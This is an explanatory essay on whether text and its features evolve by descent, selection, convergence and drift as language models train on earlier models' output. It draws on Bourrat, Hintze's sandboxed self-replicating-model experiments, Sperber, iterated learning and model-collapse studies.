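Texts that models don't copy exactly may still resemble their sources, but averaging can destroy that kind of inheritance too. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this objection to Darwin in 1867, when most naturalists assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits. Suppose an animal 8 cm taller than average mates with an average one. Their offspring are 4 cm above average, and if those also mate with average animals, the next generation is only 2 cm above. The advantage would disappear before selection could spread it very far.

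In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher described the effect on the population as a whole. If a child's trait is (x + y)/2, where x and y are the traits of two parents who paired at random, its variance is

Var((x + y)/2) = (V + V)/4 = V/2,

where V is the variance among the parents. Blending thus removes half of the variance in every generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth remains. Selection would need a huge supply of new variation to keep going. Real populations don't have this problem because genes don't blend, and even a child of medium height passes on its "tall" and "short" genes unchanged.

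With n independent parents contributing equally, the same calculation gives V/n. If the average sentence length in a new kettle paragraph were the mean for a thousand earlier pages, 0.1% of the variance would remain after one generation, leaving almost no variation for selection for short sentences to act on.

However, a paragraph's parents contribute unequally, and their traits are correlated. If the parents were uncorrelated and parent i had weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, the remaining share of the variance would be the sum of the squared weights. For example, if one page contributes half of the trait and a thousand others share the rest, about 25% of the variance remains, the same as with four equal parents. Similarity among the parents also preserves variation. If the traits of any two pages contributing to the same output have a correlation of 0.1, at least 10% of the variance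 remains, however many pages contribute. This could happen if a model draws mostly on kettle pages for paragraphs about kettles and on legal pages for paragraphs about tax.

A more basic reason for caution is that a language model doesn't have to average its sources, because it learns a probability for each continuation. If half of the pages recommend rinsing once and half recommend rinsing twice, Riis's idealised learner would recommend each option in half of its paragraphs. In this respect, alternatives in a text can both last indefinitely, as genes can, instead of blending like paint. Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because repeated rounds tend to lose rare forms.

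Blending therefore doesn't describe choices between distinct wordings, though it may describe some gradual traits, such as a tone that a developer has trained a model to use everywhere. Variation that survives still needn't be heritable in the way Lewontin's conditions require. If a model recommends rinsing twice in one paragraph and once in the next, the two paragraphs have the same parents and differ only because of sampling.

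### Selection with imperfect copies

Godfrey-Smith argues that selection doesn't need faithful copying, only some resemblance between parents and offspring. Bourrat (*In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, 2019) thinks this is right on one understanding of "evolution by natural selection" and wrong on another.

Bourrat imagines two asexual creatures that are 2 and 4 units tall. The short one has two offspring and the tall one has four. The offspring resemble their parents, but none is exactly the same height. Average height rises from 3 to 3.38. With perfect inheritance, it would have risen to (2 × 2 + 4 × 4)/6 = 3.33. By the Price equation, selection therefore accounts for 0.33 of the increase and inaccurate inheritance for about 0.05.

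These numbers have more than one possible explanation. The two creatures may have identical inherited characteristics but live in different places, with more food where the tall one lives. Their offspring stay nearby, so they grow to heights similar to their parents'. Bourrat does not count this as natural selection, because the differences all come from the surroundings. Or the creatures may differ in some inherited factor that affects height, and pass it on inaccurately. In that case natural selection occurs, along with a second process that creates new inherited differences. Bourrat calls this second process *mutation*, whether or not the changes are random and whether or not genes are involved.

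Bourrat then distinguishes two perspectives. The *contextual* perspective considers natural selection alongside whatever else is changing the population, and on this view Godfrey-Smith is right that imperfect inheritance is enough. The *pure* perspective considers what natural selection does by itself, without drift, migration or mutation. On this view inheritance must be perfect, meaning exact most of the time, because inaccurate inheritance is itself a form of mutation.

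One could object that this makes the conclusion true by definition. Bourrat replies that he first distinguished selection, drift and mutation by their causes, and only afterwards found that inaccurate inheritance belongs with mutation. That seems fair, but his conclusion is still about how to divide up the causes of change. It doesn't reduce the number of populations that can evolve, and he and Godfrey-Smith would both predict an average height of 3.38. Texts that are copied inexactly could therefore still evolve by natural selection, though selection would never be the only thing changing them.

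Whether a copy counts as exact also depends on how closely we look, which Bourrat calls the *grain of description*. Two kettle paragraphs may differ in half their words but list the same steps in the same order. If we compare only the order of the steps, the copy is exact. Some of Wei and colleagues' results suggest that models can copy better at this coarser level. They trained one model on differently worded versions of made-up biographies and another on exact duplicates. The 8-billion-weight model trained on varied wordings was better at supplying a person's other details from the name alone, provided there were enough versions.

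This makes it more plausible that facts and procedures are what evolves, but Bourrat's case of the two feeding grounds applies to them too. If two pages both list unplugging a kettle before filling it, the shared order of steps may come from how the kettle works rather than from an earlier page.

### Hintze's self-copying texts

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a preprint, describes a system in which it is easy to follow how a text passes through weights from one generation to the next. Each generation begins with a text, the *genome*, which is also a computer program. A sandboxed environment runs the program, which builds a small language model and trains it on the genome. The environment then gives the model a fixed prompt and samples its answer. This answer becomes an offspring genome, and any sampling errors in it are mutations.

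The first genome was 1,791 bytes long (roughly one character per byte). Hintze followed it for three generations, sampling the model 20 times in each, and got 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. If errors were equally likely at every byte, the rate would be about one error per 5,400 bytes. By Eigen's formula, a twofold advantage could then preserve a text of roughly 3,700 bytes, about twice the length of this one.

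Every error in these samples was fatal, because nearly any change breaks a program that consists almost entirely of code. To test whether errors are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one copy, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the program still worked. All 20 of that copy's offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them, which is clear evidence of heredity through weights.

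For the next experiment, Hintze designed a genome that copied itself badly, so that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 genomes then competed under a fixed computing budget. Each genome used part of its allowance to train its model and the rest to produce offspring, and the next 100 were drawn at random from all the offspring. Nobody scored the texts, so a genome could do well only by producing many offspring that worked.

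Over 16 generations, the rate of exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92%. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 genomes worked in the early generations, but 88 did by the end, and all 88 had inherited the same two mutations. One made the model slightly wider, and the other increased its learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. An earlier version of the experiment selected parents by how little compute they used to train their models. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parental places, and the population died out in the next generation because none of the mutant's offspring could reproduce.

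Hintze also followed single lineages whose genomes carried extra material. One carried a controller for a simple game about catching falling blocks. The environment selected the offspring with the best controllers, and the lineage had a perfect one after 107 steps. Material that didn't affect success decayed. A short story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes over 300 steps, losing its title and some of its words. In another lineage, 26 of 100 lines of general knowledge changed, and the model could afterwards answer 84 of the 100 questions. Even parts of the copying machinery decayed when they didn't affect selection. However, these lineages had only one survivor per step, and chance changes build up more easily under that condition than in large populations.

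Perfect copying ends evolution, as Godfrey-Smith's account predicts for populations with too much fidelity. In further experiments, models passed on their weights, with random changes, instead of a text. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 independently evolved a program that copied the weights without changes. Their members avoided harmful mutations, and every child was identical to its parent for the 20 generations Hintze checked.

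The last experiment used a pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 0.6 billion weights. Hintze fine-tuned it to write a genome when prompted. The program in that genome then trained a new model from random weights on up to 2 billion tokens of the parent's output, inserting the genome into that text at regular intervals. With about 1 billion tokens or more, most of the child's copies of the genome worked and many were exact.

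The child copied the parent's general abilities much less faithfully. After training on 2 billion tokens, it recovered only about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. It retained more of the facts in which the parent had the highest confidence, and its predictions matched the parent's least on text unlike the parent's usual output. We can't tell from Hintze's data whether more training would have closed the gap, because a curve that levels off at about 41% of the margin and a straight line fit the results equally well.

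These experiments are good evidence that a text can pass through weights almost intact, that its errors can be inherited, and that natural selection can make the copying more accurate, though the main population result comes from a single population. They don't establish how often this happens to text on the web, because Hintze's design supplies most of the conditions that are missing there.

The small models trained on their genome and very little else, usually until they had memorised it, whereas the kettle paragraph is one page among trillions of tokens. Each genome also had a single recorded parent, and the environment always used the same prompt. The Qwen experiment is somewhat more realistic because the child had to learn the genome along with a lot of other text, but the training program still inserted the genome on a fixed schedule.

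The other large difference is in selection for accuracy, which was very strong in Hintze's genomes because a misprint usually left them with no offspring. A shop owner, by contrast, will publish a kettle page with a misprint, and a crawler will collect it as readily as a correct one. The closest equivalents to the genomes on the web are probably standard licences and other boilerplate, which thousands of sites repeat and users can request by name. Models may copy these very accurately, but a licence with a small misprint is still about as likely as a clean one to enter the next corpus.

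## Whether resemblance comes from descent or convergence

Suppose chatbots from two companies both write that rinsing a kettle is "pivotal". The newer chatbot may have learned the word from web pages that the older one wrote. Or both companies may have trained on much the same human writing and tuned their models on similar examples of good answers, so that each model came to favour the word separately. Biologists call this second kind of resemblance *convergence*, as with the wings of bats and birds, whose last common ancestor had none. The resemblance between the chatbots counts as heredity in the text cycle only if the newer one's text *descends* from the older one's.

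### Sperber's test

Dan Sperber, the anthropologist who objected that nobody retells a story exactly, proposed a test for such cases in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). Text B replicates text A only if:

- A is a cause of B, together with background conditions;
- B resembles A in the relevant respects;
- the process that produces B gets the information that makes B resemble A from A.

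Sperber illustrates the third condition with people who reproduce a drawing from memory. They do badly with a random scribble but very well with a five-pointed star, because they recognise the star and then draw the one they already know. The first star caused the second, and the two look alike, but the details of the shape came from what the person already knew about stars. So even a chain of nearly identical drawings, each causing the next, needn't involve inheritance.

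A memetics blog replied in *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010) that everyone who knows what a star looks like must have learned it from an earlier star, so copying did take place, only longer ago. This is a fair point about stars, but it doesn't help show that the text cycle is operating. A model that favours "pivotal" certainly learned the word from some text, but a human could have written that text in 1995.

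*Replicate after reading* (2018) defends replication by distinguishing the *extraction* of information from its *evocation*, and applies the distinction at different levels of detail. In Sperber's example, the first drawing of a star evokes an outline that the next person already knows. But that person's choice to draw a star rather than a circle comes from the drawing. If they know a thousand shapes equally well, the choice carries about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1000). So whether the drawing passes Sperber's test depends on whether we ask about the choice of shape or the details of the outline.

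We can check whether a text meets the third condition by asking whether it would have changed if the earlier text had been different. Suppose a page about kettles gives a soaking time of exactly 37 minutes, and a later model reproduces the whole sentence. The number meets the condition if the model would have written 41 had the page given 41. A copied sentence usually meets it if the sentence is long or odd, while a stock sentence such as "Fill the kettle with water" usually doesn't, because the model would have written it anyway.

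A paraphrase can inherit some of its features from the source text and get others from the model. If a rival shop owner asks a chatbot to reword the kettle page, the 37 minutes and the order of the steps come from the page. The brisk tone and the word "pivotal" may come from the chatbot's weights, in which case they would have appeared even if the page had been rambling and plainly worded.

A shared mannerism, such as two chatbots' use of "pivotal", is the hardest case. The older chatbot's pages may well be in the newer one's training corpus, which would make them one of the causes of its output. The first two conditions, causation and resemblance, would then hold. But the third fails if the newer chatbot would have used the word just as often without those pages, and we can't find out whether it would have by counting the word on the web.

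Mistakes can help show where a resemblance comes from. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* contrasts copying, which treats all content alike and makes random errors, with reconstruction, in which learners fill in what they didn't take from the original and so change it in predictable directions. An arbitrary mistake that persists therefore suggests descent. Good examples are the misprint "evs." in Hintze's genomes and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", though the latter seems to have arisen twice.

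### Stable culture without copying or selection

Sperber and his allies think most cultural items are stable because people reconstruct them in similar ways. Someone who retells *Cinderella* changes nearly every sentence, but usually keeps the pumpkin coach. An *attractor* is a form that successive retellings move towards, whatever form they started from. *What are cultural attractors?* stresses that the concept is statistical. It describes a population's tendency without specifying its cause, which may be how people reconstruct what they learn, their motives or their surroundings. Language models could likewise share an attractor because of their training texts, their post-training or the requests people make of them.

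In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) call the underlying process *convergent transformation*. One item causes another, which tends to differ from the first in a particular direction. For example, Hawaiian speakers turn both "b" and "f" into "p" when they borrow English words.

The team used simulations to test whether this process can keep a culture stable. Their first model scatters 100 items at random over a square, where an item's position could represent the length and width of an arrowhead. At each step, 100 new items replace the old ones, each based on one old item. In one version, the program picks the old item at random and adds a small random error. The population then changes little from one step to the next, but its centre wanders indefinitely. In another, it picks two old items and uses the one nearer the middle of the square. This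 is a form of selection, and the population settles in the middle.

The version with convergent transformation picks old items at random, so there is no selection. Each new item usually differs from the old one in the direction of the middle, and the change can be up to twice the old item's distance from the middle. This population also moves to the middle and stays there.

The programmers built the attractor into the simulation, so it can't be used to determine whether real cultures have one. Acerbi and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept against the common assumption that lasting traditions require accurate copying or selection, and it does refute that assumption. We therefore can't infer from a stable style of machine-written prose that language models copy it from one another.

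However, the model has some heredity. The average change in position is as long as the old item's distance from the middle, but the changes vary in direction, so on average only about 61% of that length is movement towards the middle. If we ignore the edges of the square, the average position of an item's offspring is therefore on the same side of the middle as the item, at about 39% of its distance. Heritability is then about 0.39, which meets Godfrey-Smith's comparative standard even though the model includes no attempt to copy.

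In a second model, items undergo either a random copying error or a convergent transformation, and convergent transformations are more likely near the middle. Smaller copying errors make the attractor there stronger, because an item that has reached the middle is then less likely to leave.

The team uses its third model to look for signs that would distinguish selection from convergent transformation in historical records. The population starts in one corner of the square. Under selection with random errors, it moves gradually, and new items differ from old ones by about the same amount throughout. Under convergent transformation, the changes are large at first and small later. Larger populations also settle faster under selection, because there are more items to choose from, but population size doesn't affect how fast they settle under convergent transformation.

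These signs would be hard to detect in web text, since we rarely know which page came from which. Acerbi and colleagues note that convergent transformation would look more like gradual selection if it happened in smaller steps. Their method also doesn't test for descent itself, because in both versions every new item has a known predecessor.

### Inheritance by a population of poor copiers

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accept for the sake of argument that people learn inaccurately and reconstruct much of what they learn. They argue that this still leaves room for selection, and give three models to show why.

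The first model has two attractors, at 0 and 1. Each of 200 people holds an idea represented by a number between them. A learner observes someone and adopts that person's idea, but moved halfway toward 0 if it is below 0.6 or halfway toward 1 if it is above. Learners are also slightly more likely to observe people with higher numbers, by up to 5%. Nearly everyone soon holds an idea close to 0 or 1. The preference for higher numbers is much too weak to keep ideas away from the attractors, but it determines which attractor most ideas end up near, and over time the average approaches 1.

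Henrich and Boyd use the example of farm contracts in Illinois, most of which give the landowner either half or two-thirds of the crop. People may round an odd contract to one of these two shares, but the two can still compete. Similarly, a model might turn every clumsy paragraph about kettles into either a numbered list or a short essay. Selection could then change how common lists and essays are, even though no one copies any paragraph accurately.

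This doesn't contradict Acerbi and colleagues, whose square has only one attractor. With two or more attractors, reconstruction removes the differences within each group but preserves the differences between groups. The answer therefore depends on how many attractors there are, which we would have to find out separately for each trait.

In Henrich and Boyd's second model, learners who observe someone holding one of two ideas, A or B, mistake it for the other 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, a population in which 80% hold A falls to 68% in one round and 61% in the next, and soon approaches 50%. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever idea seems more common, errors have less effect. When all ten hold A, the learner adopts B only if more than five are misread, or if exactly five are and the tie is broken at random in favour of B. This happens about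 2% of the time, a tenth of the individual error rate, so the population keeps its majority idea even though its members often misread each other.

If people with idea A are twice as successful as people without it, and learners prefer to observe successful people, A spreads readily. So copying the most common variant, which Godfrey-Smith thought couldn't support Darwinian change, doesn't hinder selection here when something else favours one variant. A model that learns a licence from fifty misprinted pages can correct errors in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith can still reply that no single page is the licence's parent. Henrich and Boyd establish that the *population* inherits, in the sense that the frequencies of variants in one round depend closely on those in the previous round.

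In the third model, no copy is ever exact. N learners all try to imitate the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, and the results vary by an amount β. The change in average skill is

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

which is positive if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical shortfall is five times the spread, for example, the group improves once it has at least 84 learners. With a ratio of eight, it needs about 1,700. More variable copying makes improvement *easier*, because in a large group somebody will get lucky and outdo the original, and the next round of learners will imitate that person. The result depends on their being able to tell who did best.

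Sperber's third condition still holds in each of Henrich and Boyd's models, because what a learner ends up with depends partly on the person observed. If the error rate in the second model rose to 50%, learners would get no information from the people they observe, and the population would inherit nothing. Henrich and Boyd therefore show how little information has to pass from one generation to the next for selection to work. Experiments are needed to determine whether any passes from one language model's texts to another's.

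### Fifty retellings

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in language models themselves. They gave a model one of 20 human-written texts and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the result to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. Running each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts five times produced 1,800 chains. Programs scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

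To measure an attractor, the team fitted a line that predicts a text's score after 50 retellings from its score at the start. The line's slope, s, is calculated in the same way as heritability, but over 50 retellings instead of one. The attractor's *strength* is 1 minus the size of the slope, so a strength of 1 means that the final score doesn't depend on the original. The attractor's *position* is I/(1 − s), where I is the line's height at zero. This is the score that would, on average, stay the same through further retelling.

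Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero and had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than narrow ones. Attractors were strongest with "continue" and weakest with "rephrase", which largely preserved the texts' original spread of positive and negative tone. The end point also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

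The team found an attractor for every model, instruction and property, but their definition of an attractor is easy to meet. Any slope between −1 and 1 counts, and errors in scoring the original texts could be enough to push a slope below 1. The differences in strength between attractors are more informative, and similar patterns appeared when the team used 100 starting texts and when they reworded the instructions.

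No model in these chains trained on another's text, so the chains leave out half of the text cycle and show only what happens when people repeatedly ask chatbots to rework a page. They still give a reason to distrust resemblance as evidence of descent. If two unrelated insults both become polite paragraphs after 50 retellings, the politeness came from the model. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and positions varied between models, so the exact values probably don't hold for current ones. In 2025, Kouwenhoven and colleagues reported experiments in which language models invented words to refer to things, and the vocabularies degenerated without the right pressures.

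### Learners who fall back on their expectations

Chains of learners can be expected to have attractors for a mathematical reason. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that when each *Bayesian* learner learns from the output of the one before, the chain converges on the learners' *prior*, whatever the first learner saw. The prior is what a learner expects before observing anything, and a Bayesian learner revises it in proportion to how well each possibility explains what it observes.

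Suppose a writer of kettle paragraphs has a habit of writing either numbered steps or flowing prose, and follows that habit 90% of the time. Each new learner reads one paragraph by the previous writer and infers that writer's habit. Before reading anything, it thinks numbered steps 70% likely. By Bayes' rule,

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d),

where h is the habit, d is the paragraph, p(h) is the prior and p(d) is how likely the learner thought such a paragraph was overall. After a numbered paragraph, the learner is 95% confident that the writer favours numbered steps. After a prose one, it still gives numbered steps a 21% chance. It then adopts a habit at random in proportion to these probabilities and writes the next paragraph.

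If the first writers all favour prose, 28% of their successors favour numbered steps. The share rises to 45% in the next round, 65% after five rounds and 70% after ten. If the first writers all favour numbered steps, the share falls from 100% to 70%.

It settles there because learners who expect numbered writers 70% of the time then meet each kind of paragraph as often as they expect, so their upward and downward revisions cancel out.

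Heritability in this chain is high. A numbered-steps writer has a numbered-steps successor 88% of the time, and a prose writer has one 28% of the time, so heritability is the difference, 0.60. But the first writers' influence is multiplied by 0.60 in every round, so less than 1% remains after ten rounds. If each learner reads three paragraphs instead of one, heritability rises to 0.89 and about 30% of the influence remains after ten rounds. Neighbours in a chain can therefore resemble each other by descent while distant members of the same chain resemble each other by convergence.

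The theorem applies only when learners choose habits in proportion to their probabilities. If they always adopt the more probable habit, each learner in this example follows the paragraph it read, and the chain settles at 50%. The learners must also share one prior and learn only from each other, whereas developers change their models and keep adding human writing. Perez and colleagues defined attractors without mentioning priors, partly because they doubt that language models have priors in the sense that people do.

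Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this idea on chains that do include training, in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated text. They started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text, trained a model on them, had it write 50,000 new passages, and trained the next model on those. They ran this for ten generations, five times in each condition, with two models of about 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral.

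They derived five predictions from research on human *iterated learning*, in which people learn a small language from earlier participants and pass it on. All five held for both models. The table gives the results for Llama 2 when the team passed on everything the models wrote.

| Prediction | Result over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare grammatical constructions lose variety first | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety, the commonest quarter 88% |
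| Word forms become more regular | The regular share rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, 0.48 to 0.70 in German and 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 |
| Compositionality rises and then falls | It went from 0.41 to 0.47 in generation 3, then to 0.31 |
| The Zipf exponent falls | It went from 1.07 to 0.82 |

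A language is *compositional* if sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The *Zipf exponent* measures how steeply word frequency drops from the most common words to the rarest. Guo and colleagues interpret the exponent's fall as a loss of rare words. But a lower exponent in itself means word frequencies have become more even, so this is the least convincing of the five. Only the prediction about word forms was tested in all three languages.

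Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall of compositionality the critical test, because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only decline. The rise might simply have come from tidying up messy human text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality again rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence that tidying played no part in the original rise.

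In other runs, only 70% of the passages were passed on. When these were chosen at random, compositionality ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. When a larger model chose the passages that conveyed their content best, compositionality ended at 0.48. In human experiments too, languages keep their structure only if people have to use them to communicate as well as learn them.

The two starting corpora give the clearest evidence of convergence. They differed in compositionality by 0.11 at the start, 0.07 after three generations and 0.02 after ten. If the gap shrank by a constant factor, about 85% of it remained after each generation. This is a rough estimate from two starting points, but it fits the Bayesian chain's pattern of strong resemblance between neighbouring generations and little trace of the original text after ten.

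The design favours convergence, however. Guo and colleagues started training from the same original model in every generation, so each learner began with the same biases. Irregular verbs became about 43% rarer in their English chains, and a second team starting from the same model would probably see something similar without sharing any text with the first. Building a new model on a different corpus changes those biases and could move the attractor.

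### Inserting a marker

An experimenter can separate descent from convergence by giving some texts a trait that no model would arrive at by itself. One way is to make two copies of a corpus that includes kettle pages written by an older model, and change the soaking time on some of those pages to 37 minutes in one copy and, on the same pages, to 41 minutes in the other. The experimenter then trains one model on each copy, with the same starting weights and document order, and asks both for advice on kettles.

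If the first model tends to write 37 and the second 41, the number came from the older model's pages, since the two models differ in nothing else. If both write 30, the number most kettle pages give in this invented example, they have reconstructed the advice from those pages. Using two markers guards against the possibility that a model would tend to write one of the numbers anyway. Training several models on each copy, with different starting weights, would show how much the answers vary by chance.

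The marker has to appear on enough pages, because models seldom retain text that occurs only once in their training data. A single page with an unusual number would probably leave no visible trace, so a negative result after one insertion would be almost uninformative. The experimenter should vary the number of marked pages and keep them off the public web, where other people could quote them and other developers could collect them.

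If the first model writes 37, the experimenter can train a third model on the first model's output, without the marked pages. If 37 then appears in the third model's answers, it will have completed another turn of the text cycle.

Even a clear success would show only that an arbitrary number can descend in this way, not that "pivotal" did, because other causes may lead models to use that word. To test a mannerism, the experimenter has to vary how common it is in the machine-written pages. Suppose "pivotal" appears on 40% of the machine-written kettle pages in one copy of the corpus and on 10% in the other, and the models trained on them use it in 22% and 19% of their answers. The pages differ by 30 percentage points and the answers by 3, a slope of 0.1. The word would then be slightly heritable through the older model's pages, but most of its popularity would come from somewhere else.

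## Whether texts succeed because of what they contain

Even if experiments with marked pages showed that a habit such as numbering steps passes from one model's text to another's, the habit could still spread or die out for reasons unrelated to numbering. Natural selection requires texts with numbered steps to leave more descendants *because* their steps are numbered.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Balls of several sizes start at the top of a sealed tube, above a series of shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls get all the way down. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. Shaking the tube therefore results in selection *of* green balls, but the selection is *for* small size. The smallest balls would still reach the bottom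 if somebody painted them red.

The same thing can happen to web pages. Suppose a crawler saves half of the pages on large sites and a tenth of those on small sites, regardless of their content. Large sites use numbered steps more often, so 40% of the numbered kettle pages are on large sites, compared with 10% of the others. The crawler then saves 26% of the numbered pages and only 14% of the rest, although numbering makes no difference on either kind of site. An experimenter could test whether numbering matters by removing the numbers from a random half of the numbered pages and checking whether the crawler saved fewer of them than of the other half.

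In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this population scores low on S, the degree to which success depends on an individual's intrinsic features. Being on a large site is not an intrinsic feature of a page, since the same words could appear on a site that nobody visits. This advantage also doesn't pass through the weights. A model can learn from the page to number its steps, but its next paragraph ends up wherever the next user publishes it. The editors of the large sites may have chosen numbered pages because readers follow them more easily. If so, there was selection for numbering, but the editors did it before the crawler arrived.

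Location can also disadvantage machine-written text as a whole. Visokay and colleagues found more than twice as much of it at the poorly linked edge of the web as at the centre, so developers who prefer well-linked sites will collect less of it, even if they have no preference about wording.

### Chance in word frequencies

*Drift* is change caused by chance in sampling. Riis starts with the simplest language model, which records how often each word occurs but not the order. In each round, the model generates M words at random in proportion to those frequencies. This text replaces the corpus, and the next model's frequencies are computed from it.

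This process is exactly the *Wright-Fisher model*, the geneticists' standard description of drift, in which every member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the old one. If a word has frequency x now, its number of occurrences in the next corpus follows a binomial distribution, and its new frequency x′ satisfies

E[x′] = x and Var(x′) = x(1 − x)/M.

The expected frequency stays the same because the process has no preference for any word. The actual frequency wanders, though, and if it ever reaches zero the word has gone for good, since the model can't write a word to which it gives no probability. A word of frequency p is missing from M sampled words with probability

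(1 − p)^M.

A word with a frequency of one in a million should appear once, on average, in a corpus of a million words. The chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. In a corpus of a trillion words, it should appear a million times, and the chance that it doesn't appear is around 10^−434,000, which is effectively zero. At that size, the word's frequency would typically change by about 0.1% of its value per turn, so chance alone would need something like ten thousand turns to change it by 10%.

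Drift therefore can't explain much about the frequency of "pivotal" in a modern corpus. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise find that with many samples per generation, models of simple distributions take a long time to forget the original. But drift matters a great deal for anything that occurs only once or twice, however large the corpus, and nearly every long string is that rare, including the exact wording of the kettle paragraph.

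Riis also considers a corpus in which new text replaces only a fraction α each turn. A word that fills k of the M positions will eventually either disappear or take over the whole corpus. Its chance of taking over is k/M for any α, so replacing less text only slows the process. A word that occurs once has a chance of about αe^(−α) of disappearing in a single turn, which is 37% with full replacement and 19% when a quarter of the text is replaced. These results assume that nobody adds new human writing.

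Geneticists call the takeover *fixation*. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses "total collapse" for the equivalent state of a language model, in which one token has all the probability. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compared such loops to Wright-Fisher drift before Riis worked out the mathematics for text.

Riis ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that predict each word from the two before it. When each turn replaced all of the text, 41% to 47% of each author's distinct words remained after twelve turns, but only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. When each turn replaced a quarter of the text, 83% to 86% of the distinct words remained.

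In a side experiment, Riis added rare misspellings to the Austen corpus. After a few turns, many of them had disappeared and the correct spellings had a larger share. Nothing in the loop checked spelling, and rare correct words disappeared too, so correctness itself does not explain the change. Pure drift should reduce the number of different misspellings without lowering their combined frequency on average, so the growing share of correct spellings must come from luck in a small pilot or from some other feature of the model. One candidate is *back-off*. When the model meets a pair of words it has never seen, it predicts the next word from the second word alone, or from overall word frequencies if that fails. Riis notes that this replaces distinctive prose with generic prose and so gives common forms an extra advantage.

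Drift also gets in the way of selection. Suppose a new wording occurs once, and each occurrence leads on average to w occurrences in the next generation. In a large Wright-Fisher population, the probability u that its line survives satisfies

u = 1 − e^(−wu).

With w = 1.1, u is about 0.18, so a wording with a 10% advantage still dies out 82% of the time. With w = 2, a wording dies out 20% of the time. A new phrase on one web page has worse odds than these, because models seldom learn anything from a single page.

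### Losing out for being rare

A form can decline steadily even in an infinitely large corpus, where sampling luck has no effect. One cause is the *temperature* setting, which developers use to make a model's choices more or less predictable. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour whatever is already more likely.

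For example, suppose a model writes "rinse" nine times out of ten and "swill" the rest of the time, and every model in the cycle writes at a temperature of 0.8. The share of "swill" falls from 10% to 6% in the first turn and 3% in the second, and after five turns it is about 0.1%. The change always goes in the same direction, so it isn't drift. "Rinse" would have lost in the same way if it had started as the rarer word, so the fall isn't selection for anything in the word either. In the Price equation, it belongs to the transmission term.

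Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 in their ten-generation chains and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. Some of the rare constructions that their models lost probably disappeared because of these settings rather than by chance.

Vanmassenhove calls losses like these technological selection. In one example, translation programs rendered the English "president" as the masculine *président* far more often than as the feminine *présidente*, and when her team trained such programs repeatedly on their own output, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. She also writes that current models discard rare forms indiscriminately, which makes "selection" an awkward word for it. Her usage does have a precedent in biology, where *frequency-dependent selection* means that a variant's success depends on how common it is. But rarity isn't an intrinsic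 feature of a word, so a process that removes whatever is rare can make language more uniform but can't select wordings for their usefulness.

### Model collapse and fresh human writing

The idea that models deteriorate when trained on their own text became famous in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" in *Nature*. They reported that rare events disappeared first and that successive models moved towards the most probable sequences. Their result applies when generated text largely replaces human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data they already have. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic text, but reports several studies in which enough real data prevented or reduced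 it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates how much difference the real data make. Let P* be the human distribution of next tokens, P₀ the first model's distribution and λ the synthetic share of each new corpus. After t rounds,

P_t − P* = λ^t (P₀ − P*).

If 90% of every corpus comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh human text, 35% of the original discrepancy remains after ten rounds and 1% after 44. So even a small share of fresh human text eventually removes most of the discrepancy. Recovery is much slower if developers keep all earlier text. If the pool grows by the same amounts each round, the discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−f), where t is the number of rounds and f is the fresh share of the additions. When f is 10%, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the discrepancy.

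The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner, so it leaves out drift. In Hardt's equations, a model that trains only on its own output stays the same, whereas with Riis's finite corpora it loses words. Hardt also assumes that the human distribution doesn't change, which is doubtful if people pick up habits from chatbots.

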